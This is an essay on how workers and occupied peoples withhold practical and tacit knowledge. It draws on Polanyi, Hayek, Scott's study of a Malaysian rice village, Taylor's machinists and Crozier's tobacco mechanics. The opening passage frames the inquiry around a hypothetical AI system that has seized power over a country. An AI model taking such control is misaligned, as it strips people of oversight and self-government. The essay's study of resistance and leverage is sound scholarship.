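# Withholding Practical Knowledge as Resistance: What Workers and Occupied Peoples Achieved, and Whether It Could Slow an AI

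## What practical knowledge is and how people withhold it

Withholding practical knowledge is a form of resistance in which people who know how to do a job keep that knowledge from whoever controls the work. Workers have done it to managers, and occupied peoples to armies. Suppose an AI system took power over a country but still needed the people who know how particular power stations, electricity grids and towns work. Could those people stop it, or at least slow it down, by not telling it what they know?

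No AI has held that kind of power, so most of the evidence comes from conflicts between people: rice farmers and landowners, machinists and engineers, air traffic controllers and the US government, and civilians and an occupying army. We can compare these cases only if we know what kind of knowledge people held and how they withheld it.

### Practical and tacit knowledge

Practical knowledge is knowing how to do a particular job in a particular place. People learn it mostly by doing the job. Suppose a woman has run a small town's waterworks for twenty years. The drawings show every pipe and valve, and the manuals give the pressure at which each pump should run. But she knows that one valve sticks in cold weather and opens only if she first turns it back a little, and that the gauge on the north tank reads high. She can hear when a pump bearing is about to fail, though she could not say exactly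 what she hears.

Her ear for the bearing is an example of tacit knowledge, the part of practical knowledge that its holder cannot fully put into words. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy and whose *Tacit Knowing* (1962) began with cycling and swimming. A cyclist knows how to keep her balance but cannot say how she does it. She may even have a wrong theory of it and still cycle well.

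Polanyi explained this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat. If he looks at the bat instead, he misses the stroke. In general, a skilled person attends to the whole performance and is aware of its details only through what they contribute to it, so turning attention to the details disrupts the skill. That is one reason even an honest expert's list of steps tends to leave things out.

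Polanyi answered two obvious objections by arguing that learners must discover part of a skill for themselves, even with the help of motion studies or a teacher. Motion studies, which break a skill into elementary movements, recover some of what the performer could not tell, and Polanyi thought them useful in training. But he pointed out that a learner who has mastered every movement still has to find the knack of putting them together. People also teach skills all the time, but he said this works only if the pupil makes an intelligent effort to follow the instructions, and in doing so discovers something the teacher could not say.

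People also recognise things without being able to say fully how they do it. Polanyi described how British police had witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, yet the result was still only one clue among others. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice, Gold, and recognised Gold only in a film of him walking about. Doctors who diagnose at the bedside and taxonomists who classify insects rely on the same ability, which they acquire through years of practice. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell."

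### Knowledge of a particular time and place

Much practical knowledge is not tacit. The waterworks operator could explain in one sentence that the gauge reads high. Such a fact is hard for an outsider to learn because only the operator knows it and nobody else would think to ask.

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the Austrian-school economist Friedrich Hayek based an argument against central economic planning on this kind of knowledge. He granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he pointed to another kind, "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples were a shipper who makes a living by filling half-empty tramp steamers, an estate agent who knows of passing opportunities, and anyone who knows of a machine standing idle. Such knowledge is scattered among many people in often contradictory bits, and it goes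 out of date quickly. Central planners cannot get it from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together items that differ in location and quality, and those differences may matter for the decision. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy.

Hayek wrote that other people can benefit from someone's knowledge of time and place only if they leave the decisions that depend on it to that person or make them with that person's "active coöperation". He was writing about efficiency, not resistance, but a person whose active cooperation a planner needs can also refuse to give it.

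In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the Yale political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott used the Greek word metis for practical, local knowledge, as opposed to general rules and plans. He traced how large state schemes such as Soviet collectivisation and forced resettlement in Tanzania went wrong. The social science blog Understanding Society describes forestry as an especially clear case. Scientific foresters worked from a simplified model of the forest, while villagers knew its ecology, and German methods did serious ecological damage when they reached Southeast Asia. *Seeing One's Intellectual Roots*, a review by the economist J. Bradford DeLong (1999), places Scott's book at the end of the Austrian school's long campaign against central planning.

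The disasters Scott describes are good evidence that plans need metis. They are weaker evidence about resistance, because a scheme can fail for lack of local knowledge even if no one hid it. Often the planners did not ask or did not listen. Hayek's shipper is also in an easier position than Scott's villagers, because he can sell the use of what he knows, while they face a state that can move them by force.

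### What people cannot say and what they will not say

A person may fail to pass on knowledge because she is unable to or because she does not want to. The sociologist Harry Collins (2000), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, separated the two in a study of physicists. He used "tacit knowledge" more broadly than Polanyi, for whatever scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot set out, or have not set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He found five kinds:

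- Concealed knowledge: the holder does not want to reveal the tricks of the trade, or a journal has no room for them.
- Mismatched salience: the holder does not realise that the other person needs telling, and the other person does not know what to ask.
- Ostensive knowledge: words and pictures are not enough, but showing or pointing works.
- Unrecognised knowledge: the holder does something in a certain way without knowing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit.
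- Uncognizable knowledge: people do something, such as forming acceptable sentences in their own language, without knowing how.

Concealed knowledge is the most important of the five categories for a study of resistance, because it is the only one that involves a deliberate choice. Collins thought it "not very interesting" philosophically, since its limits are practical.

His case concerned the "quality factor", or Q, of sapphire, which measures how slowly a vibrating crystal comes to rest. For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University had reported values up to 400 million at room temperature. Until the summer of 1999, nobody outside Moscow had measured a value above about 50 million. In 1998, members of a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then spent a week in Glasgow, but the Glasgow group still did not get a high value.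 Checkhov came back the following summer, and after another week the group measured a Q above 100 million.

Some of what the Glasgow physicists had been missing was easy to state. Checkhov hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and he halved the time they spent pumping air out of the chamber, since a rougher vacuum was good enough for trial runs. Other parts were hard to describe. The thread needed a film of grease, and a Russian publication had mentioned pork fat, but there are no words for the right amount. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow group also learned from him how long to persist. He would go on for days, varying the set-up by tiny amounts, before he believed a reading.

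Even here, where both groups wanted the transfer to succeed, an outsider could not easily have told secrecy from oversight, and Collins himself could not always tell why something had gone unsaid. He attributed the silence about the length of the thread and the degree of vacuum to concealed knowledge, to mismatched salience, or to both. Some Western scientists had wondered whether the Russians had better crystals. The Russians apparently did little to clear this up, and suggested that their crystals might have come from military work.

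That difficulty can make deliberate concealment harder to detect. If the waterworks operator tells an occupier that she cannot explain how she keeps the pressure steady, she may be telling the truth, and the occupier has no quick way to find out. Threats and rewards can make her reveal what she is hiding, and may make her work while someone watches, but they cannot make her describe what she is unable to describe. In his later book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins distinguished "relational" tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if somebody made the effort. A patient questioner could get a good deal of the operator's knowledge by making that effort.

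### Forms of withholding

Withholding means keeping back knowledge that the controlling power wants. Much of it is what Scott, in a study of a Malaysian rice village, called everyday resistance, meaning quiet acts that can be denied. His *Two Cheers for Anarchism* lists foot-dragging, pilfering, dissimulation, sabotage and desertion among these acts, and explains that people choose them because open defiance is more dangerous. A soldier who deserts, for example, avoids the risk of being shot for a failed mutiny. Foot-dragging, which means working more slowly or less well than one could while appearing to comply, gives a manager less to punish than a strike does. Scott held that thousands or millions of such acts can together greatly affect wars, taxes and property. He also asked how much disaffected work had weakened the economies of the Soviet bloc, but did not claim to know.

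The ways of withholding knowledge run roughly from the safest to the most dangerous for the person who uses them. The waterworks operator, now working for an occupier, could choose any of these:

1. Silence. She does not mention the faulty gauge. Nobody asked about it, and there is no act for anyone to discover.
2. Feigned ignorance. Someone asks why the north tank keeps running low, and she says that she has no idea. She is in trouble if a colleague has told the occupier that she knows.
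3. Vague or useless answers. She says that it depends on the weather, or hands over a thick manual that does not mention the problem. She has now left a record, but a poor explanation is not proof of bad faith.
4. Literal obedience. She runs each pump exactly as the manual requires and corrects nothing. When workers do this together it is called work-to-rule, and it slows the work because written rules never cover everything a job needs. The effect is plain to see, and her defence is that she followed orders.
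5. False information. She gives the wrong setting for a valve. An inspector can test the statement against the plant, and a lie that comes to light shows intent.
6. Sabotage. She deliberately damages equipment, output or information. This goes beyond merely not helping, and it is the act most likely to leave physical evidence.

The order is approximate, and it assumes a controlling power that wants some proof before it punishes. Under a power that shoots hostages whenever the water fails, silence may bring as severe a punishment as sabotage. The categories also overlap, since giving false information about a valve is sabotage if the aim is to burst a pipe.

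False information can waste weeks of work for the people who rely on it, as an honest mistake in the sapphire work shows. Checkhov had left a crystal in Glasgow that he believed was good. The group spent three weeks on it and tried twenty different suspensions. When they wrote to him, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the crystal was not as good as he had said. They never suspected him, because they had worked beside him and trusted his skill. A deliberate liar would need the same trust, which an occupier or a hostile employer has less reason to give.

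Research on ordinary workplaces offers a similar classification. Connelly, Zweig and colleagues (2012) ran three studies, each with a different method, of what they called knowledge hiding, in which an employee intentionally withholds something a coworker has asked for. They distinguished it from hoarding, which is accumulating knowledge that nobody has requested. Their results pointed to three related forms of hiding. In rationalised hiding, the employee gives a reason for not answering, such as that the file is confidential. In evasive hiding, she promises an answer that never comes or gives a partial one that leaves out what matters. In playing dumb, she pretends not to know. Distrust predicted all three forms, though each also had its own predictors.

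Catherine Connelly, interviewed for Canadian HR Reporter's *Examining 'knowledge hiding' within organizations*, ranked the three forms by how much deceit they involve, with playing dumb at the top. Rationalised hiding may involve no lie, but it reveals that the knowledge exists and who has it. That does little harm between colleagues, but under an occupation it could make rationalised hiding the most dangerous of the three, and a convincing show of ignorance the safest. The studies also concern people who work for the same organisation, where being found out usually damages a relationship. Wiggins and Wang (2025), in *Secrets in the shadows*, single out evasive hiding and playing dumb as particularly harmful to trust at work. This research is therefore a good guide to how people hide what they know, but not to how they behave when the person asking can jail them.

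### Knowledge, labour and leverage

A worker who withholds knowledge may still turn up every day and work hard. A strike is different because workers withhold their labour, which the employer loses whether or not they know anything special.

Most real stoppages withhold both labour and knowledge. Suppose the waterworks staff walk out and the occupier replaces them with an equal number of equally strong soldiers. If the water flows normally the next morning, the strike withheld little besides labour. If the soldiers turn every valve and the north tank still runs dry, they lack the staff's knowledge. When a stoppage withholds both, it is hard to say afterwards how much of the damage came from missing knowledge. Tacit knowledge is even harder to separate from labour, because people pass it on by working alongside others. Had Checkhov refused to travel to Glasgow, he would have withheld both.

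Leverage is the loss that people can impose by withholding their knowledge, given the substitutes available to the controlling power. A substitute is anything that lets that power do without a given person's knowledge, such as another person, a machine, a record or a redesigned process. If V is the value of the work with the person's help, and S is its value with the best substitute after paying for that substitute, then leverage is V − S. Leverage can be small even when the knowledge is essential, because the controlling power may have several ways of getting it.

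The loss also depends on how long a replacement takes to learn the job. Suppose the waterworks delivers 100 units of water a day with the operator's help and 70 without it. If a replacement learns the plant at a steady rate over sixty days, the town loses about 900 units in all. If the operator's predecessor left good notes and the learning takes ten days, the town loses about 150, even though the operator knows just as much and the shortfall on the first day is still 30 units.

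Collins described several ways in which a difficult skill becomes routine, each of which can produce a substitute for the original experts. People meet and explain what had not been obvious. Scientific advances let them describe what they had been doing without noticing. More people pick up the skill by working together, even if nobody can yet explain it. Someone builds the procedure into equipment that anyone can use. By September 1999 a member of the Glasgow team had reportedly repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford without a Russian present, and an Australian group had briefly reported its own replication, using tungsten wire. For about two decades, only the Russians had achieved the result, but this is weak evidence of how much leverage withholding a skill gives, because Collins blamed missing tacit knowledge for only part of the delay and nobody was trying to extract the method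 by force.

Tacit knowledge therefore protects people better against questioning than against observation. The operator cannot describe what a failing bearing sounds like, but an engineer with a microphone and a record of past breakdowns might train a machine to detect the sound without asking her anything.

Writers on economic planning disagree about how far AI can replace local knowledge. *Could AI Undermine Hayek's Point About the Limits of Central Planning* (2026), a post on the American political blog Hot Air, quotes the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig, who argue that AI makes central control "more feasible and more efficient" and so encourages larger firms with less freedom for local managers. *AI won't fix central planning*, a Cosmos Institute essay that takes Polanyi's side, describes a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a customer asking for more time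 to repay a loan. She takes in his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he differs from last time as a single impression, and could not list the cues. A machine might still learn to respond to them, but it would need examples, and people who set out to withhold their knowledge could leave the records it learns from thin or fill them with errors.

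## Rice farmers and combine harvesters in a Malaysian village

When combine harvesters arrived in north-west Malaysia in 1976, the reapers and threshers could not protect their jobs by hiding what they knew. The machines cut and threshed rice by a different method, so their owners did not need to learn anything from the villagers who did the work by hand.

*Weapons of the Weak* (Scott, 1985) describes how the poor of one village responded. Scott lived among its roughly seventy households, in the state of Kedah, for fourteen months between 1978 and 1980. He gave the village the pseudonym Sedaka and disguised the villagers' names too.

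### Double-cropping and lost wages

Farmers in Sedaka began growing two rice crops a year in 1972, when an irrigation scheme gave them water for a second season. Poor households gained at first because there were two crops to plant, cut and thresh, and wages rose. Many families relied on this work because they had little land. The half of the village with the least land owned only 3 percent of the villagers' rice land.

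Higher wages also made it profitable to invest in large harvesting machines. Cutting and threshing a relong of rice (0.71 acres) by hand cost about M$28 (Malaysian dollars) in 1971 and M$60 by 1976. Combines harvested 15 percent of Sedaka's rice land in the irrigated season of 1977, 60 percent two years later and more than 80 percent in 1980. Scott estimated that smallholders and landless labourers lost two-thirds of the wage work available to them.

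He also asked households what they had earned from each harvest before and after the combines spread. The answers came from memory, so they are approximate.

| Household | Harvest work | Earnings before | Earnings after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karim, who rented 2 relong | Threshing | M$300–400 | About M$100 |
| Rosni, a widow, and her eldest daughter | Cutting | M$350 | M$70 |
| Mat "halus" and his wife, landless | Threshing and cutting | Nearly M$600 | M$200 |
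| Pak Yah, his wife and four children, landless | Threshing and cutting | Up to M$1,400 | About M$800 |

These were heavy losses in a village where the poorest twenty-two households had an average net income of M$2,291 a year. The poor lost food as well. Women and children from at least fourteen families used to glean the fields after the harvest, beating out the grains left on the threshed stalks. A family typically collected three or four sacks this way, but combines left very little to glean.

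### Sabotage and silence

The first attacks came in 1970, when officials tested small experimental harvesters near the town of Jitra. Villagers threw batteries into irrigation ditches, smashed carburettors and put sand in the fuel tanks. They stole nothing, which suggests they wanted to stop the machines. They worked at night, and when the police came, any neighbours who knew the culprits claimed to know nothing. The authorities never prosecuted anyone.

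Feigned ignorance therefore protected the saboteurs. A villager called Tok Mahmud told Scott that he knew exactly where to put barbed wire or nails to jam a combine, but would not go into detail in case the police arrested his friends. Silence could not keep the sabotage going, however. Owners posted night watchmen, officials issued public warnings, and by 1979 the attacks had almost stopped. Villagers in Sedaka either could not recall an attack there or would not admit to one.

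### The transplanters' boycott

In Sedaka, men threshed the rice, while women reaped it and transplanted the seedlings from nursery beds to the fields. A combine could cut and thresh the crop, so farmers who hired one no longer needed skilled reapers, but they still needed people to transplant. The same groups of women usually did both jobs for a farmer, so a group that had lost its reaping work, and with it about half its seasonal earnings, could refuse to transplant for him.

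Three of the village's five groups, each with six to nine members, tried this in 1977. They let farmers know through intermediaries that they would be reluctant to plant for anyone who had hired a combine the season before. When planting began, they told these farmers they were busy and could not come yet, rather than refusing outright. The excuse was plausible because only about a dozen farmers had used the machine and the women had plenty of other fields to plant. The other two groups did not join the boycott but would not take the work either. Meanwhile, the boycotted farmers' seedlings were getting too old, and a late crop might not ripen before the irrigation water stopped.

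After more than two weeks, six farmers, who cultivated nearly 100 relong between them, let it be known that they were bringing in outside workers. The boycott collapsed because the women feared losing the work for good, and they sent word that they would plant within a few days. Three of the farmers cancelled the outside gangs and three went ahead anyway. One of the three who went ahead, Haji Salim, used his political influence to bring in transplanters from Thailand.

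The women could delay the planting, but they could not stop farmers from hiring others to do it. Transplanting takes care and practice, but women in other rice villages could do it just as well. Sedaka's own groups sometimes travelled thirty miles to plant. On one of these trips Rosni, who led a boycotting group, found out that she was working for a farmer whom the local women had refused because he had used a combine. She told Scott that she was "sick at heart", but the job was nearly finished. The women were withholding labour and a common skill, so their only leverage was the delay while a farmer found someone else. They also needed the money, so they could not hold out for long.

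Villagers spoke with awe of Permatang Buluh, twelve miles to the north, where the poor had kept the combines out for three seasons. A tenant there told Scott that the large farmers had been afraid, and hinted at machetes. Unusually many people there depended on wages, and the headman was a part-time harvest worker. Even so, most farmers there were using combines by the time Scott visited.

Farmers also began to do without transplanters by broadcasting, which means scattering seed directly on the field. Broadcast rice grows unevenly and without rows, so it is harder to cut by hand, but the owners of the combines charged no more to harvest it. Villagers sowed 15 percent of their land this way in the main season of 1979–80 and nearly 40 percent two years later. By making broadcast rice cheap to harvest, the combines reduced farmers' need for transplanting, the one job that still gave the women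 bargaining power.

### Careless threshing and a strike by sick men

Threshers had more success where farmers still needed them. They beat each sheaf against a tub, and in 1979 farmers paid them about M$2 per sack of grain. The first two or three strokes dislodged 80 to 90 percent of the grain, but getting most of the rest could take six or seven. A thorough worker filled five or six sacks a day, while a man who stopped early could fill ten, and his wife and daughters could then glean what he had left on the stalks.

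This kind of carelessness was hard to punish, because the thresher was visibly working fast. Farmers knew about it, and many walked around the field supervising, though they could have saved money by threshing themselves. Scott, who threshed alongside the villagers, noticed that the number of strokes fell when the farmer was in a far corner or preparing a snack. But the farmer could check the stalks and did not have to hire the same man the next season. Mat "halus", whose family gleaned more than anyone, seldom got threshing work in Sedaka.

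The threshers won a clear victory in the irrigated season of 1979, after heavy rain had flattened much of the crop and farmers had to gather it by hand or lose it. On two farms, all the threshers agreed to stay away the next morning and sent word that they were ill or had urgent work elsewhere. One farmer considered bringing men from his in-laws' village, but they could not come for three days, and by then the damp would have ruined most of the rice he had already cut. The walkouts helped to make M$3 a sack the new minimum. The threshers won because the crop would spoil before replacements could arrive. Their skill was no rarer than that of the women who transplanted rice, whose employers had found other workers in time.

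### Pilfering and the tithe

Poor villagers also stole rice, usually a sack at a time from fields where farmers had left it overnight. Scott estimated that they took twenty to twenty-five sacks in one season, less than 1 percent of the village's harvest. Most of the victims were among the richest third of households. The rice mattered more to the thieves than to the victims, since it equaled over half of what farmers gave away after the harvest as a private Islamic gift. Scott twice heard poor men joke that stolen rice was a gift one took for oneself. Combines also reduced theft, because a farmer who hired one could gather and store his whole crop in a day.

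Withholding information from the state achieved much more. In *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), Scott described how Malaysian farmers evaded the official Islamic tithe, a tax of one-tenth of the rice harvest. Some never registered their land. Others understated their acreage or crop, handed over less than they had declared, or delivered damp grain mixed with straw and stones. In a local sample that Scott thought representative, the state received less than a fifth of what the law required.

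Rich and poor farmers both resented the tithe, so a man who hid his harvest had little to fear from his neighbours. The government could have prosecuted thousands of farmers, but it held back because it did not want to lose their votes. The evasion shows how much people can keep from a state that chooses not to enforce its demands, but a stricter government might have collected far more.

### Do small acts add up?

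Scott compared such small acts to the tiny animals that together build a coral reef capable of wrecking a ship. His 1989 essay cites larger examples. The historian Armstead Robinson estimated that as many as 250,000 men deserted from the Confederate army or avoided conscription during the American Civil War. In Hungary, farmers had hidden an estimated 1.3 million acres from the state by 1954. Scott argued that two decades of false reports about land and harvests in China helped force the government to abandon collective farming after 1978.

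He also gave a case in which the same methods ended in disaster. By 1930, Soviet farmers had hidden or destroyed so much grain and livestock that the state could not get the food it wanted. Stalin responded by forcing them into collective farms. By the estimate Scott used, the deportations, executions and famine that followed killed at least ten million people.

Small acts of resistance add up most easily when each one reduces the same total, as every hidden sack reduced the tithe. Women in many villages around Sedaka tried boycotts, but these partly cancelled out because women from one village planted the fields that women in another had refused to plant. Even a large combined effect does not determine how a government will respond, since Hungary's rulers relaxed their demands while Stalin increased his. It is also difficult to say how much farmers contributed to a reform like China's, because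 other pressures were at work.

### Public and hidden transcripts

Scott distinguished between what subordinates say in front of the powerful and what they say among themselves, which he came to call the "hidden transcript". Hamzah, a poor labourer, kept quiet when Haji Kadir, the largest landowner in Sedaka, underpaid him for filling sacks, because he might need to ask him for work again. In private he told Scott, "I am angry in my heart."

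Scott saw the same pattern when he went from house to house asking about incomes. When a poor man gave his income, a richer neighbour would often interrupt to say it was higher. Nobody openly contradicted a rich man, but over the next few days poorer villagers would take Scott aside and tell him that the man's harvest had been bigger than he claimed.

Scott concluded that the greater the difference in power, the more the weaker side conceals. The poor of Sedaka knew a good deal about what the rich thought of them, because the rich spoke more freely and the poor had good reason to listen. The rich suspected that the poor's deference was a pose but could not easily find out what the poor thought.

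The distinction was also part of an argument about whether the poor accept their position. As Lahusen explains, Scott denied that domination is deep enough to stop subordinate classes from forming a resistant culture of their own. When villagers said it was useless to protest against the combines, Scott took this as resignation rather than a belief that the machines were legitimate. Private complaints support this reading, although he acknowledged that villagers did not tell an outsider everything.

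### The dispute over everyday resistance

Critics have asked whether an act counts as resistance if the person did not intend it that way. Scott's definition requires an intention to resist the claims of a more powerful class or to advance the claims of one's own, but it does not require success. The boycott qualifies because the women explained what they were trying to do. Theft is harder to classify because thieves seldom explain themselves and may steal only because they are hungry. Scott answered that resistance and need often cannot be separated as motives. An eighteenth-century English poacher wanted rabbit to eat, and he may also have rejected the gentry's claim to own wild game.

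In Stellan Vinthagen's *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020), Scott suggested a way to tell the difference. Villagers punish a man who steals from people like themselves, but they will not testify against one who poaches from an aristocrat. Events in Sedaka partly support this. When a villager called Samat offered a landlord M$20 more in rent and took over a relong that Rokiah had been farming, her family stopped speaking to his. But silence can also come from fear. Haji Kadir once saw a man stealing rice from a neighbour's field and told nobody, because he thought the thief would rob him next.

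Another objection is that quiet resistance changes little and may even help people put up with their conditions. The historian Eugene Genovese argued that American slaves who stole or shirked were generally protesting against breaches of an arrangement to which they had otherwise adapted. Scott replied that scholars who count only open, organised defiance as resistance may end up measuring how harsh the repression is. Events in Kedah support his point. In January 1980 about ten thousand people demonstrated in the state capital over the price of rice, and police arrested more than ninety on the spot. Nobody from Sedaka was detained, but opposition supporters there were frightened for weeks.

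The anthropologist Lila Abu-Lughod warned in *The Romance of Resistance* (1990) against treating every act of defiance as a triumph over power. Among the Bedouin in Egypt, she saw that young women who defied their elders by buying cosmetics and lingerie were becoming dependent on the market instead. She proposed studying resistance to find out how power works. Matthew Gutmann, in *Rituals of Resistance* (1993), objected that Scott's approach drew attention away from open, collective movements, which in Latin America often existed alongside quiet resistance.

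Scott made modest claims for Sedaka. *Thought Provokers*, a page of extracts from his book, includes his warning that these weapons are "unlikely to do more than marginally affect" exploitation. He did think that they prepared people for open action. In the interview he told Vinthagen that workers join a strike because of loyalties they have built up by drinking together and complaining about the boss. The threshers' walkouts fit that account, since they succeeded only because every man stayed away. But many of Sedaka's poor dealt with the loss of harvest work by leaving for building jobs in the cities, where a married man could save M$200 or more in a month or two. That probably did more than pilfering to make village life bearable, and Scott counted it among the reasons open protest was rare.

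Vinthagen also pointed out that in countries such as Sweden people often resist openly in daily life, and that employers know when staff slow down. Scott held to his view that everyday resistance has to be hidden, and said that people need it less where they can speak without being jailed or shot. But he accepted the criticism that powerful people use the same methods. He said officials in Massachusetts had once cut welfare spending without changing the law, by making the forms as long as possible and opening the offices at hours inconvenient for women with children.

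## Machinists under Taylor and mechanics in the French tobacco monopoly

The women who refused to transplant rice in Sedaka were replaceable because women in other villages had the same skill. Factory managers have often depended on men who were harder to replace. American machinists of the 1880s hid how fast they could work until an engineer, Frederick Taylor, began to time them and experiment with cutting metal. Mechanics in French cigarette factories in the 1950s were more successful at keeping their knowledge of repairs secret, partly because nobody could dismiss them.

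### Systematic soldiering

"Soldiering" was American slang for working slowly on purpose. In *The Principles of Scientific Management*, the engineer Frederick Taylor (1911) blamed some of it on laziness, but he thought most of it was "systematic soldiering", which workers did with the aim of "keeping their employers ignorant of how fast work can be done".

They had a good reason. Many firms paid by the piece, and according to Taylor, practically every employer had in mind a maximum that a given class of worker should earn in a day. Suppose the maximum is $2.20, and a machinist paid 10 cents a piece makes 20 pieces a day, earning $2.00. He could make 40 and earn $4.00, but only until the employer noticed and cut the rate to 5.5 cents. He would then have to make 40 pieces a day to earn $2.20, and if he went back to 20 he would earn $1.10.

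If an employer will pay a man at most M a day and believes the man can make Q pieces a day, the employer sets the rate at M/Q per piece. A man who makes all Q pieces earns M, however large Q is. Working faster raises his pay only until the employer cuts the rate, but if the employer's estimate is low, he can earn the same money with less effort.

The new rate also applies to everyone else on the job. If ten men do it and one makes 40 pieces a day for 25 working days, he gains $50. After that, all ten must double their output for an extra 20 cents a day. This is why workers put so much pressure on one another. Older men taught the rule to younger ones, and Taylor overheard a twelve-year-old golf caddy explain it to a new boy. The caddies earned by the hour, so hurrying reduced their pay, and the others would beat a boy who went too fast.

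Any machinist could have told his employer in one sentence how long a job took, so this was not tacit knowledge. But employers relied on their own fading experience, casual observation and records of the quickest time for each job. They seldom demanded a faster pace without a record proving it was possible, so workers took care never to set such a record. Even men on a daily wage held back, fearing that the firm would later use the record to fix a piece rate. Workers in modern field experiments have hidden faster methods for similar reasons.

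Many workers also believed that higher output would put men out of work. Taylor called this a fallacy and gave the example of shoes, which machinery had made so cheap that the industry employed relatively more people than before. He did not dispute that employers cut rates.

### Taylor's fight at Midvale Steel

Taylor learned about soldiering, or deliberately working slowly, at the Midvale Steel Company. He joined its machine shop in 1878 as a labourer, ran a lathe, and within months became gang boss over the lathes. The machinists had agreed on a speed for every job, which kept output to about a third of what he considered a good day's work. They told each newcomer how much to do and drove out anyone who did more. When Taylor was promoted, they said they would throw him over the fence if he broke the rates. He answered that he was now on the side of the management.

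The struggle that followed lasted about three years. Taylor dismissed some of the stubborn men, lowered the wages of others and cut piece rates. He also hired inexperienced men and taught them the trade himself, after they promised to work at full speed once they had learned it. He could do this because he was a trained machinist, so the others' skill at the lathe gave them little protection. But his recruits had to live and work among the men they were meant to replace, who put so much pressure on them that they slowed down or left.

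The machinists also broke machines in ways that looked accidental and told the superintendent that Taylor was driving them too hard. Few foremen could withstand this, because owners could not easily tell sabotage from wear. Taylor thought his employers believed him because he did not come from a working-class family. They let him make the man in charge of a broken machine pay at least part of the repair cost, and he put the fines into the workers' sickness fund. The breakages soon stopped. Taylor did not have to prove intent to impose a fine, so machinists could no longer escape punishment by making the damage look accidental.

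By the end, output had risen a good deal and in many cases doubled. For men who started at a third of what Taylor considered a good day's work, doubling would still leave them a third short of it, even though he could sack and fine them. Taylor is the main source for this, and he had reason to exaggerate both the resistance and his success because he was promoting a system of management. But he also reported that when friends in the shop asked whether they should produce more, he admitted that in their place he would fight it too, because they would work harder for the same pay, which did not help his case.

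### Turning the workers' knowledge into rules

As a foreman, Taylor believed that the men under him together knew ten times as much as he did. He asked the company's president, William Sellers, for money to study how long each kind of work should take. Sellers agreed, mainly to reward Taylor for the higher output, and expected little to come of the study.

Taylor later made this the first duty of managers everywhere. They were to gather their workers' traditional knowledge, "classifying, tabulating, and reducing this knowledge to rules, laws, and formulae". Workers had learned their trades by watching the men beside them, and hardly anyone had written the methods down, so there might be fifty or a hundred ways of doing each part of a job. An engineer with a stopwatch could compare them and choose the quickest. A planning office would then give each man written instructions at least a day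 ahead, with the method and the time allowed. He would earn 30 to 100 percent extra if he finished on time. Firms that train AI systems on their employees' documents and recorded actions have a similar aim of collecting what their workers know.

Timing a job with a stopwatch doesn't show the best way to cut steel. A machinist has to choose how fast the work should turn and how far the tool should advance with each turn, and experienced men did this by judgement. Taylor began testing these choices at Midvale in 1880. Over twenty-six years he and his colleagues recorded between 30,000 and 50,000 experiments and cut more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel into chips. They found twelve variables that mattered, including the hardness of the metal and the depth of the cut, and designed slide rules that gave the right settings in less than half a minute. In one demonstration they made a machine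 work between two and a half and nine times as fast as it had under a first-class mechanic who had run it for ten or twelve years.

Taylor did not need the machinists to put their tacit knowledge into words, because these trials let him learn how steel behaves by cutting it. The machinists could hide how fast they could work, but they could not stop him from experimenting. The trials took a quarter of a century, and few managers could have spent that long on a single skill.

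Workers had less to gain from the bargain than Taylor claimed. At Bethlehem Steel he chose a labourer, whom he called Schmidt, to load pig iron under the orders of a man with a watch. Schmidt's daily load rose from 12½ tons to 47½, and his pay from $1.15 to $1.85. The company's labour cost per ton fell from 9.2 cents to 3.9 cents. At the old rate per ton, Schmidt would have earned $4.37 a day. The company kept most of the gain, as the Midvale machinists had expected.

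Taylor also wrote that in nearly thirty years no one working under his system had gone on strike. In August 1911, the year his book came out, moulders at the US Army's Watertown Arsenal walked out after managers dismissed a man for refusing to work under a stopwatch.

### Programmed machine tools

In *Forces of Production* (1984), the historian David Noble described a later attempt to move the machinist's knowledge into an office. After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to automate a machine tool. In record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part while a tape recorded the machine's movements, so that the machine could repeat them. In numerical control, a programmer worked out the tool's path from a drawing and coded it on punched tape, so no machinist had to make the part first.

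Numerical control won, and Noble argued that managers favoured it partly because it promised to take control of the work away from machinists. He also stressed the role of Air Force money. The technical case was strong too, since numerical control could produce curved aircraft parts that would have been very hard to shape by hand. Its success is therefore poor evidence that control over workers was the deciding motive.

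Noble's account of the shop floor is more useful here. A programmed machine made good parts only if the tool was sharp, the casting was the right size and the programmer had made no mistakes. Operators had to notice when a tool was cutting badly, adjust the speed, and stop the machine before it ruined the part. They could use the same speed control to run a good cut more slowly than necessary. An operator who wanted to make trouble could also simply let the machine follow a faulty tape.

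Programmers had taken over much of what machinists used to know, but the operators' leverage did not shrink in proportion, because these machines and the parts they cut were expensive. From 1968, managers at General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, let operators in one section organise their own work in the hope of better results. The company ended the experiment in the 1970s, and Noble attributed this to managers' fear of losing authority.

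### Mechanics in the tobacco monopoly

A factory manager can plan how to cut a part, but he cannot know which machine will break down tomorrow or what will be wrong with it. In *The Bureaucratic Phenomenon* (1963–64), the French sociologist Michel Crozier found that this uncertainty gave mechanics unusual power in the state tobacco company, which made Gauloises and Gitanes cigarettes in factories all over France. He called the company the Industrial Monopoly.

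Almost everything else in these factories followed a rule. Kuty (1997) explains in *L'analyse stratégique crozérienne et la nouvelle approche des intérêts* that the head office in Paris set the output norms, and seniority determined who worked at which machine. Each workshop had between 60 and 120 production workers, about four-fifths of them women, and a dozen mechanics. Workshop heads supervised production but had no say over the mechanics. According to *Les ateliers du Monopole Industriel*, a French teaching case based on Crozier's survey, the mechanics answered to the factory's technical engineer, and each had sole charge of three machines.

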